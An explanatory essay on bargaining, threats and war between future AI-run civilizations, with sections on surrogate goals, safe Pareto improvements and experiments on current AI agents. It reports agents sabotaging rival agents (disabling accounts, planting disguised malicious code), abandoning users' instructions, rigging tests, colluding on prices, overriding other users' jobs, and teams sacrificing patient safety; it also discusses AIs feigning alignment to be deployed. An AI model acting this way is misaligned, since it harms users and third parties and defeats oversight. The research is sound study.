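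An AI that faithfully served a few people who want others punished forever would be human-aligned and extremely dangerous. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed that humanity should create a hell for evil people if none exists, answered "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers. Survey answers are weak evidence of what someone would do with real power.

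The same post finds that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, although its classifications involve a lot of judgement. Fanaticism also makes bargaining harder, because someone who regards a territory as sacred won't divide it, and someone certain of victory will overestimate what they would gain by fighting. An AI might correct the overconfidence while keeping the sacred values. Many people would probably give up their wish for revenge if they thought about it carefully, but *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that sadism and fanatical retribution might survive even careful thought.

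Ordinary compassion can narrow the range too. Suppose A believes that B fills its galaxies with suffering, and so considers a galaxy in B's hands half as bad as one of A's own is good. A then has the same preferences as the spiteful civilization in the example, and it too will fight rather than accept a share below 55. But B may be able to remove A's objection by treating minds better, whereas it can't satisfy a spiteful neighbour without accepting a loss. Compassion can also widen the range. If A has no objection to how B lives, but minds its own casualties so much that its loss from war is 30 instead of 15, it will accept any share above 30.

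A human-aligned civilization could even plan to fight. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, a forum post, proposes that humanity broadcast what it knows about alignment, together with a promise that its future superintelligent AI will fight any AI that doesn't share the values of its own creators. Humanity's AI would also fight aligned AIs whose makers heard the promise but didn't make the same one. Fighting could mean physical war or making huge quantities of whatever the other AI hates. The plan is meant to get misaligned AIs to change their own goals in advance to escape punishment, and to get one built on Earth to spare something for humans for the same reason.

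The proposal assumes that a civilization's chance of victory grows with its resources, and its resources with the cube of its age. If one AI has been expanding for a billion years and the other for half a billion, the older one has an 8/9 chance of winning. But where defence has the advantage, most of those extra resources are too far from the border to help, so a threat of conquest isn't very credible. A civilization could still threaten to make what the other AI hates, but this would fail against AIs that never heard the threat or had already committed to ignoring it. According to the post, it is doubtful that such a broadcast is feasible, since Earth's radio signals are legible for only a few hundred light years. The proposal is speculative and comes from a single forum post, but it shows how a wish to protect good values can lead to a policy of war.

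### Is alignment enough to prevent unwanted wars, and is it necessary?

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its human overseers want. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?*, a narrower companion to Clifton's post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers only conflict that the overseers would have rejected, on reflection, when they deployed the AI. This excludes wars that the overseers wanted, which are a problem with the overseers.

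An intent-aligned AI could still start an unwanted war, but only if it lacked some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstood what its overseers wanted, and no consultation with them corrected the problem before it acted. For example, it might misjudge how bad they would consider a war. Or it might understand that but misunderstand how they would want it to approach a hard bargaining problem, and so commit too early to a demand they would have thought reckless.

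On Earth, an AI could often avoid such mistakes by asking before it did anything irreversible. Light lag would prevent an AI at a distant frontier from consulting home in time, so it would have to rely on its own judgement and whatever its makers had told it about bargaining. The argument that alignment isn't sufficient is therefore considerably stronger in space than on Earth.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* similarly argues that AIs on one planet aligned with different people will have incompatible aims, because people want incompatible things, and that these AIs may act on their aims too fast for any human process to settle the dispute. Distance would slow such disputes in space, but two human-aligned branches of one civilization could still inherit incompatible aims from the people they are aligned with.

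The argument that alignment isn't necessary starts from the possibility that some broad traits are easier to influence than exact goals. Suppose developers train two AIs to guard vaults and keep whichever earns more reward. They may have no idea what either AI will want, but they can predict that each has a reason to reduce the other's reward and might come to value doing so. If the developers stop comparing the two, they remove that pressure even if both AIs turn out misaligned. Similarly, someone watching human evolution might not have guessed that people would come to care about music, but could have predicted from competition between groups that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

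This works only if developers intervene early enough. Once an AI with a fixed goal understands its training, it may behave well only to get deployed, and further training may teach it only to look peaceful. Macé and colleagues describe two remaining possibilities. If early habits shape an AI's final goals, developers have to predict which habits a given kind of training produces and how those habits will turn into goals. If early habits don't affect the final goals, developers have to hope that training doesn't favour an AI that only pretends to share the training objective. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that spite can be reduced in a misaligned AI, but they think some of the measures are cheap enough to be worth trying.

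The argument that alignment isn't sufficient to avoid conflict is therefore stronger than the argument that it isn't necessary. The first depends only on an AI making mistakes about bargaining, while the second depends on developers being able to shape one part of an AI's values after failing to shape the rest.

### Who starts wars, who is easier to threaten, and whose losses matter?

Misaligned civilizations are probably somewhat more likely to start wars, but the difference looks small. Competition in training might leave some of them spiteful, and nobody would have chosen how they bargain. Most people don't want war and would presumably want their AI to avoid it. But an indifferent AI has no ideological cause to fight for, and the misjudgements and clashing demands that worry researchers most can affect any civilization. Human-aligned civilizations would be more likely to start wars if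 most of those that reached the frontier served fanatics, or people who thought it their duty to stop others from living wrongly.

Human-aligned civilizations are easier to threaten, and the difference is larger here. A threatener can use simulated suffering as leverage over an AI that cares about suffering anywhere, but not over one that cares only about its own paperclips. Removing spite from a human-aligned AI could also weaken its bargaining position. In the example, the minimum share it will accept drops from 55 to 45, so a rival that knows this can offer less. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is. The conclusion would reverse if misaligned AIs commonly cared about events outside their own territory. An AI that hated the existence of some easily made object anywhere in the universe would be as easy to threaten as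 one that hated suffering, and its makers might not have thought about how to protect it.

By human standards, the losses of a human-aligned civilization matter more. If two paperclip-making AIs destroy a galaxy of paperclips, hardly anything humans value is lost. Macé and colleagues therefore argue that conflict can do great damage to the future when at least one side is aligned enough to have something of value to lose. The most worrying combination is a misaligned threatener and a compassionate victim, because the threatener doesn't mind causing suffering that the victim very much wants to prevent.

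Even so, it matters how a misaligned AI from Earth would behave, because its alien neighbours might be worth protecting. Forethought suggests that at least a small share of aliens have values that overlap with ours. If humanity loses control of its AI, that AI could trade peacefully with such aliens or ruin them. The victims of a war could also include conscious minds that a misaligned AI created for its own purposes, and their suffering would matter regardless of the AI's goals. If misaligned civilizations were full of happy minds, destroying one could be as great a loss as destroying a human-aligned one.

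## Which bargaining dispositions would reduce the harm?

Researchers have proposed several bargaining dispositions that a compassionate civilization could give its AI to reduce the harm when a threat fails or two demands clash. Most of them would leave the AI's main goals unchanged. This matters because a civilization that stopped caring about suffering to make itself safe from threats would give up what it wanted to protect.

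### Giving threats a harmless target

In the earlier example, the victim yields half the time to a demand for 100. When it refuses, the threatener inflicts a harm of 400 and loses 20 by doing so. The victim loses 250 on average, and 200 of that comes from threats the threatener carries out.

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that the victim's AI adopts so that threateners target it instead. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent that comes to hate platinum spheres with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres. Suppose an AI hates such a sphere as much as the original harm, and that making one also costs the threatener 20. If the threatener threatens to make a sphere instead, the AI still yields half the time, so the threatener still gains 40 on average. But when the AI refuses, the threatener makes a harmless sphere rather than causing the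 original harm. By the victim's original values, its average loss falls from 250 to 50, all of it from the resources it hands over.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year. Surrogate goals make failed threats harmless but don't stop successful ones, so a civilization would also want other protections.

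The AI has to take threats to make spheres seriously, even though nothing its makers care about is at stake. If it yielded to only 20% of them, a threatener would gain 4 on average, compared with 40 from threatening the original harm, so it would threaten the original harm instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes an AI that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about its original goals. If the AI yields to 51% of threats to make spheres and 50% of threats of the original harm, the threatener gains 41.2 on average by threatening to make spheres, and the victim loses 51.

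The threatener also has to believe that the AI cares about the surrogate goal. A victim that only pretended to hate spheres could ignore every threat to make one, so a threatener has good reason to suspect a trick. If only 80% of threateners believe the victim and aim at the sphere, its average loss is 90. Baumann points out that disbelief leaves the victim no worse off than before, since its AI responds to threats of real harm as it always did. But once an AI has a surrogate goal, it has a motive to hide it, because publicity invites threats. It is easier to announce the goal before adopting it, or to build it in from the start. A neighbour that could inspect a copy of the AI could check whether the goal is real. As with a refusal policy, threateners would have to learn of the goal in time.

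A badly chosen surrogate goal could attract more threats. Suppose a victim yields only 10% of the time, too rarely to make the original threat profitable. If the threatener loses only 5 by making a sphere, rather than 20, threatening to make one becomes profitable, and the victim loses 10 on average to every threatener that was previously deterred. The victim is still better off overall if more than about 3% of threateners would have made the original threat anyway. Baumann recommends a surrogate that is neither easier nor harder to threaten than the original goal. A surrogate that makes threats less profitable might lead threateners to punish anyone who adopts one, and they would aim that punishment at the original goal.

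For a civilization that hates simulated suffering, the obvious substitute is a meaningless program that takes just as much computing power to run. The two would then cost about the same to run, whatever happened to the price of computers or energy. Costs are harder to match for other kinds of harm, and *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that a threatener may have private information about its own costs.

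An expanding civilization would also need its settlements to adopt the same surrogate goal. Baumann gives the example of a family whose members all want Alice to live. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threatener may go back to threatening Alice's life, because that puts pressure on the whole family at once. Settlements that share a hatred of suffering have the same problem. They can't easily coordinate once they are millions of light years apart, so the civilization would have to choose their surrogate goal before launch.

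AI systems can already imitate a surrogate goal fairly well. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) presents 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a user, for example by saying they will spread damaging rumours about a restaurant. In a second version of each scenario, the threatener says they will burn an equivalent amount of their own money instead. The aim was for the model to give in to both threats equally often.

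Fine-tuning the model and using a three-step procedure both worked much better than instructing it to treat a threat to burn money as an ordinary threat. In the procedure, the model first decides whether it faces a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context. The fresh context leaves out the fact that the original threat was harmless, which could otherwise lead the model to refuse. This procedure also had the fewest side effects, but an outsider would still need to verify that the AI always ran it.

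### Keeping the demands but not the war

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that are certain to leave none of them worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines SPIs for players who let representatives play on their behalf, where the change is a new set of instructions to the representatives.

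In the paper's main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or hold back. By default, both countries raise armies, since an unarmed country would lose badly to an armed one.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs if both countries are armed | Payoffs if neither is armed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
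| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries agree to raise no armies, and they instruct their commissions to act as if a clash of demands were still worth −3 to each side. The commissions then weigh the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that when they clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In one equilibrium of the game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can make this agreement without knowing how often their commissions would clash and without agreeing about who deserves the desert.

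Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is less plausible, because a commission that knows no war can follow might demand more unless it cannot depart from its instructions.

For civilizations, the equivalent would be to bargain as before but replace any war with a simulation or a lottery. In the frontier example, a lottery with the same odds as the war would leave each side 15 better off on average than fighting. A lottery is safer than a detailed simulation, which might contain minds that suffer. The loser would still have to hand over its share.

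Recent papers propose more kinds of SPIs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies SPIs based on promises that the other side can verify afterwards, such as a promise to disarm. These might suit civilizations that can't read each other's programs but can see whether a galaxy is empty. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players also destroy some of their own gains, pay each other, or involve an outsider. In tests on random two-player games, payments made SPIs substantially more common.

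The most surprising scheme has the players sell an outsider the right to a payment if neither backs down. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, two drivers lose 9 each if neither swerves, and every other outcome gives them a total of 6. They agree to play a symbolic version instead, so they never crash. If neither swerves in the symbolic game, they take an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, as in a crash. The outsider buys this right in advance, and the drivers split the price. If the outsider thinks each driver has a one in six chance of not swerving, the chance that neither swerves is 1/36, and the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67.

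Two rival civilizations could similarly give border galaxies to a third instead of destroying them in a war. The danger is that the third civilization would profit whenever the other two clashed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer can't influence the players, but that would be hard to guarantee if the buyer were a powerful neighbour.

### Reasons to hold out

An SPI leaves nobody worse off if everyone adopts it and makes the same demands as before. But each side might worry that the other will demand more once a clash is less dangerous. Suppose two civilizations would each make a firm demand half the time, so that they fight in 25% of cases. If both expect a lottery to replace any war, both will always make firm demands. This does no damage if the lottery goes ahead. But if it fails more than a quarter of the time, perhaps because their ways of making commitments are incompatible,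 they will fight more often than if they had never expected a lottery.

The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two safeguards. Under the first, an AI makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. Under the second, which is stricter, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An AI that always demands 60% meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the SPI to fall back on. In the example, only the stricter condition prevents the extra wars, but researchers disagree about whether it is necessary.

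Even if neither side raises its demands, the two may want different SPIs. If A proposes a lottery and B proposes a fixed split, they have replaced one bargaining problem with another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments tend to make this new problem harder, because they let the sides divide the gains in more ways.

### Bargaining with different ideas of fairness

An agent that insists on its own idea of a fair deal will fight anyone who sincerely holds a different one. If the agent instead accepts whatever the other side calls fair, it encourages others to invent standards that favor them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposes in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that an agent can accept a deal it considers unfair, provided that the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair.

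In the earlier example of conflicting fairness standards, A thought it deserved 67% of the frontier, while B thought A deserved 62%. Under Yudkowsky's rule, A could take 62% and B could take just under the 33% that A considers fair for B, leaving about 5% of the frontier empty. B gains nothing by exaggerating its fair share. If it claims that A deserves only 55%, A gets less, but B still gets just under 33%.

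Yudkowsky has also described a graded refusal that relies on chance. Suppose that A considers a 60–40 split fair and B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that leaves B with more than 40. A accepts just rarely enough that B would have done better by making the fair offer. B gets 25 from war, so if B tries to keep K, A accepts with a probability slightly below

(40 − 25) / (K − 25)

| Share B tries to keep | A accepts slightly less than | Chance of war is slightly more than |
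|---|---|---|
| 41 | 94% of the time | 6% |
| 45 | 75% | 25% |
| 50 | 60% | 40% |

A small, honest disagreement about fairness therefore rarely leads to war, while a greedy offer often does. A civilization would have to make this policy known in advance, and the other side would have to believe that a random draw could start a war.

Both methods address incompatible demands, and both require the two sides to agree roughly on how much each side values each outcome. They are also weak against spite. A spiteful B would gladly claim that A deserves only 55%, because B values lowering A's share for its own sake. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes Yudkowsky's idea to more players by giving each a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

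### Fallbacks for when demands clash

A similar idea helps agents choose between safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider agents that bargain by submitting programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default demand and a fallback. If the defaults would clash, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and both carry out an outcome that appears on both lists. If the lists have nothing in common, the defaults stand. An overlap is easier to find with lists than with a single proposal from each side.

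In the earlier example of firm demands, A won't accept less than 70 and B won't concede more than 50. If they fight, A gets 45 and B gets 25. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, given certain beliefs about the other side, each agent does at least as well by adding a particular kind of outcome to its list. Once both have done so, each is sure to get at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. If the possible efficient splits run from A's demand to B's, A gets at least 50 and B at least 30.

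Each side then does no worse than if it had given in completely. Up to 20% of the frontier may go to waste, but both sides are better off than if they had fought. A can safely offer this fallback because B gets no more from it than from accepting A's original demand, so B has no reason to hold out for it.

The main assumption is that nobody punishes an agent for offering a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda questions this, because an agent that doesn't use fallbacks might see an offer as weakness and demand more from anyone who makes one. The agenda also reports a flaw in the published procedure, which extends the fallback even to a program that has become more aggressive in renegotiation. Offering the fallback only to programs that haven't become more aggressive seems to fix this, but the researchers haven't confirmed it formally. Each agent must also be able to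 check how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances, which would be hard for two civilizations unfamiliar with each other's computers.

A fallback can be useful even if it doesn't bring peace. In one of the agenda's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Their fallback is for both to attempt a takeover without using the device. Similarly, two civilizations that couldn't agree on a border might still rule out vacuum decay and simulated suffering.

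Fallbacks could also be layered. A civilization might first make its demand, then propose a lottery if the demands clash, then accept a split like 50 and 30 if the other side rejects the lottery, and fight only if that fails too. More layers give the two sides more chances to agree, but also more chances to misread each other.

### What should an AI commit to early?

An AI that makes a rigid demand before it has considered fallbacks may be unable to add one later. Its developers could accidentally cause the same problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. They would have to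 word it carefully, since a misaligned AI might try to present other value changes as surrogate goals.

A cautious AI may still need to make some commitments early. A refusal policy deters only threateners that learn of it in time, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that too much delay could prevent helpful commitments as well as harmful ones. An AI may even have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If it sets its demands first, knowing that it will adopt the surrogate goal later, it has little to lose from being stubborn, because its stubbornness would provoke threats against a goal it doesn't yet hold.

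A reasonable rule for contact between galaxies would be to commit early to limits on the damage from failed bargaining, but wait before committing to any particular share of the frontier. A civilization can decide before meeting anyone that it will accept a lottery in place of a war, but it can't sensibly decide that it deserves 60% of a frontier it hasn't seen. The weakness is that a neighbour may gain an advantage by committing to a large share first, at least if it can make its commitment visible.

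### Deferring to older civilizations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests a much broader disposition. The "cosmic host" is the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galaxy-scale civilizations, superintelligences, beings running a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms, much as countries do. Its members might develop them by dealing with one another directly, or by predicting one another's choices without meeting.

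Bostrom argues that we should build AI that would be a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates, respects the host's norms and doesn't insist on its own. He compares this to a guest following the rules of a house. His reasons are partly prudential, since the host may treat us according to how we behave, and partly moral, since older and wiser minds may know more about ethics than we do. If members of the host were in conflict, a good citizen might help by proposing settlements that suited both sides.

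The proposal mainly addresses clashes between different standards. If two civilizations both looked for an established rule about borders instead of inventing their own, they would be less likely to make incompatible demands. Bostrom also mentions giving an AI goals that limited resources can satisfy, which might be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes. Such an AI would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so it would have little reason to risk a war.

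But nobody knows what the host's norms are, or whether there are any. The argument requires ancient civilizations to reason in ways we would recognize, to coordinate over enormous distances, and to have stable preferences about places they don't control. An AI would also have to discover those preferences. Light lag makes this harder. Neighbours can check what happens at their shared border but not deep inside each other's territory, so any working norms might cover little more than borders. And if a rule holds only because the strongest civilization can impose it, we may have a prudential reason to obey it but no moral one.

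In early 2026, a researcher informally tested whether language models would adopt this attitude. The researcher had AI delegates with different philosophical views draft two sets of principles, one assuming a 10% chance that a cosmic host exists and the other a 90% chance. Several models then applied these principles to 30 moral dilemmas, many of which set human welfare against something larger. With the 90% version, Gemini 3 Pro moved furthest towards the answers the host was supposed to favour. GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, and Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans. The results suggest that written principles alone may not be enough to instil deference, but they are preliminary, and the scenarios drew on stories that the models had probably seen in training.

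Deference also makes an AI easy to exploit. If it wanted to obey older civilizations, a neighbour could pretend to be one. The AI could protect itself by asking for evidence that other civilizations follow the supposed norm, but from one border it might not be able to see any others.

### Who gains from a disposition?

A surrogate goal mainly helps the AI that has it, or at least the people whose values that AI serves. In the example, it saves the victim 200 and leaves the threatener's gain unchanged. A policy of never making threats mainly helps the neighbours, although it may also make a civilization more welcome as a trading partner. Fallbacks help both sides, so each has a reason to adopt them even if it doesn't care about the other. Developers might want all of these, since Earth's descendants could end up on either side of a threat. An AI redesigning itself would have a reason to keep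 the dispositions that help it.

Willingness to yield prevents wars and failed threats, but the other side can exploit it. If B knows that A will accept any share above 45, B has no reason to offer the 60 that both might otherwise have considered fair. The problem is worse with threats, because a threatener that knows an AI will give in whenever refusing would do more harm than complying can demand almost 400 instead of 100. It will also never have to use the 20 needed to carry out its threat. Every other civilization that hears of its success then has a reason to try the same thing.

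## How do present AI systems behave in disputes, and can training change it?

AI agents already have disputes with each other over computers, budgets and calendars, and researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries. These systems are far weaker than any that could run a civilization, and their disputes last hours rather than millions of years. But experiments on them can test parts of the theory, such as whether agents assume the worst of each other and whether threats make opponents yield.

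### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew that this was an accident.

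After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, and then only by using less force. No model chose any of the eight available concessions in 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. It also escalated further in the games with deadlines, where it typically peaked at threats of all-out attack rather than nuclear posturing. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

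A settlement that is losing its local advantage has some reason to act before the advantage is gone. In all of Payne's games between a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted, and Powell explains many wars the same way. But the instructions to the rising side encouraged this reasoning, because they included the line "this opportunity may not come again".

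The absence of concessions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Every game had a winner, so there may have been no settlement that both sides preferred to fighting. In Fearon's model, such a settlement always exists.

Payne argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 found each other highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but never went beyond posturing in 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, and the two games used different scenarios, so they can't separate the effect of credibility from those of the model and the scenario.

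### A turf war over a server

Agents can also fight when nobody has told them that they have a rival. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model, initially unaware of each other, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models, for up to four hours per run.

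All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. This resembles the Hobbesian trap, except that the agents' tasks really did conflict, and the agents were wrong only in thinking the obstruction was deliberate.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The agents made truces when they realised that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile rivals. However, the more capable Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. This can work on a server, where an agent can restore an account afterwards, but attacking first with relativistic projectiles would be disastrous.

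In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the dispute by comparing how well their programs performed. The agent programming in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result. The contest replaced a destructive fight, much as in a safe Pareto improvement, but the agents could still gain by choosing which tests to use. The losers also gave up on their users' instructions, so a peaceful settlement between AIs may not be one that their users would have accepted.

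Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Anthropic put three to eight competing sellers in a simulated market. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices through the public listings.

Copies of a model often make the same choice, but they don't necessarily benefit from it. An agent that expects its copies to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate, because they will then cooperate too. But in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could talk, and all of them did worse as a result.

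### What separate agents lose

Much of the damage in disputes over shared resources comes from poor coordination rather than fighting. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two setups across 77 scenarios and five recent models. In one, each user had a separate agent, and in the other, a single agent acted for everyone. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't.

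As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were too forceful, stopping or cutting back another user's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so less than once per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually scored higher in the runs where this happened, so it mostly hurt particular users rather than the group.

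The takeovers weren't necessarily spiteful either, since they freed up budget for other jobs. A test for spite has to let agents harm a rival at a loss to themselves, which neither this experiment nor the turf war did. The earlier finding that some models act to beat a peer as well as to raise their own score is closer to evidence of spite.

In another group of scenarios, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking, and one user had made a special request. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47–67% of runs. Light lag would make this problem far worse for civilizations.

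Agents that think alike also need a way to take on different roles. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running the model Sol completed 6.00 on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. The numbers made no difference for groups running another model, Haiku. Civilizations that arose independently would probably be different enough to take on different roles without such help, but two branches of one civilization might not be.

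### Safe alone, less safe in a team

Even agents with the same goal can behave worse together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. Each was told to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both.

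The teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

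Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it was harming patients, or fix the harm once they found it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link is much weaker on the news task. Settlements along a border could fail in the same way if each waited for the others to propose a truce.

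Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

### Do the remedies carry over?

Paliskara and colleagues also tried to fix their teams' failures, and the table gives success rates with and without some of the changes they made. For the personal assistants, the researchers reran only cases that had failed, so the "without" column shows how often a second attempt succeeded with no change.

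| Change | Model | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: stricter rules for booking urgent patients | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 91.8% |
| Personal assistants: only a lead agent can place the order | Opus 5 | 45.5% | 47.4% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 30.3% | 29.4% |
| Personal assistants: no order until the agent has read its messages | Opus 5 | 45.5% | 73.1% |
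| | Sonnet 5 | 30.3% | 62.3% |

A lead agent made almost no difference to the personal assistants, but it helped teams of every size that shared a computing budget, so which remedy works depends on what is going wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy worked in more settings. It nearly closed the gap on the news task for four of the five models, and a version of it improved the ethics of consulting proposals written by teams of Opus 4.1 agents. But the researchers had to introduce it again for each task, which is different from giving an agent a disposition it carries into new situations.

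Training might change how AI systems behave in disputes. Oesterheld and colleagues came closest to testing one of the dispositions proposed for civilizations when they gave language models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of their 101 threat scenarios and tested it on the other 32. After training, its responses to threats to burn money closely matched its original responses to ordinary threats. This is a modest test of whether the training carries over to new scenarios, because GPT-4 had drafted all 101 in the same format.

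As a side effect, the training also shifted the fine-tuned model's choices by roughly 9 percentage points in situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure, which rewrites the threat before the model responds, shifted them by only 1 to 5 points. An AI with a surrogate goal should care about that goal only when someone makes a threat, or it will waste resources protecting something worthless.

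Oesterheld and colleagues noticed another problem before they added any surrogate goal. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to harmful ones. A surrogate goal is of little use to an agent that already gives in to threats of any kind, and the researchers had to adjust their instructions to the models to get more sensible behaviour. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Claude 3 series, so newer models may respond differently.

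### What makes a trait spread in training?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect on a model's traits with the Price equation, which biologists use for evolution:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is how strongly an attempt shows a trait, w is how strongly training reinforces that attempt, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to get more reinforcement. The second term covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next.

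Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at negotiation include a threat, and training reinforces these attempts 1.5 times as strongly as the others. If nothing else changes, the share rises to 27% after one round. This can happen even if the developers didn't mean to reward threats, because the trait can "hitchhike" when attempts that contain threats score well for some other reason. In a test on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems, the equation accurately tracked changes in the model's internal features over 20 training steps.

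How common a trait is before training also matters. With the same advantage, a trait that appears in 1% of attempts rises to just 1.5%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer". Developers who want cooperation to spread would therefore benefit from making it common before reinforcement learning begins.

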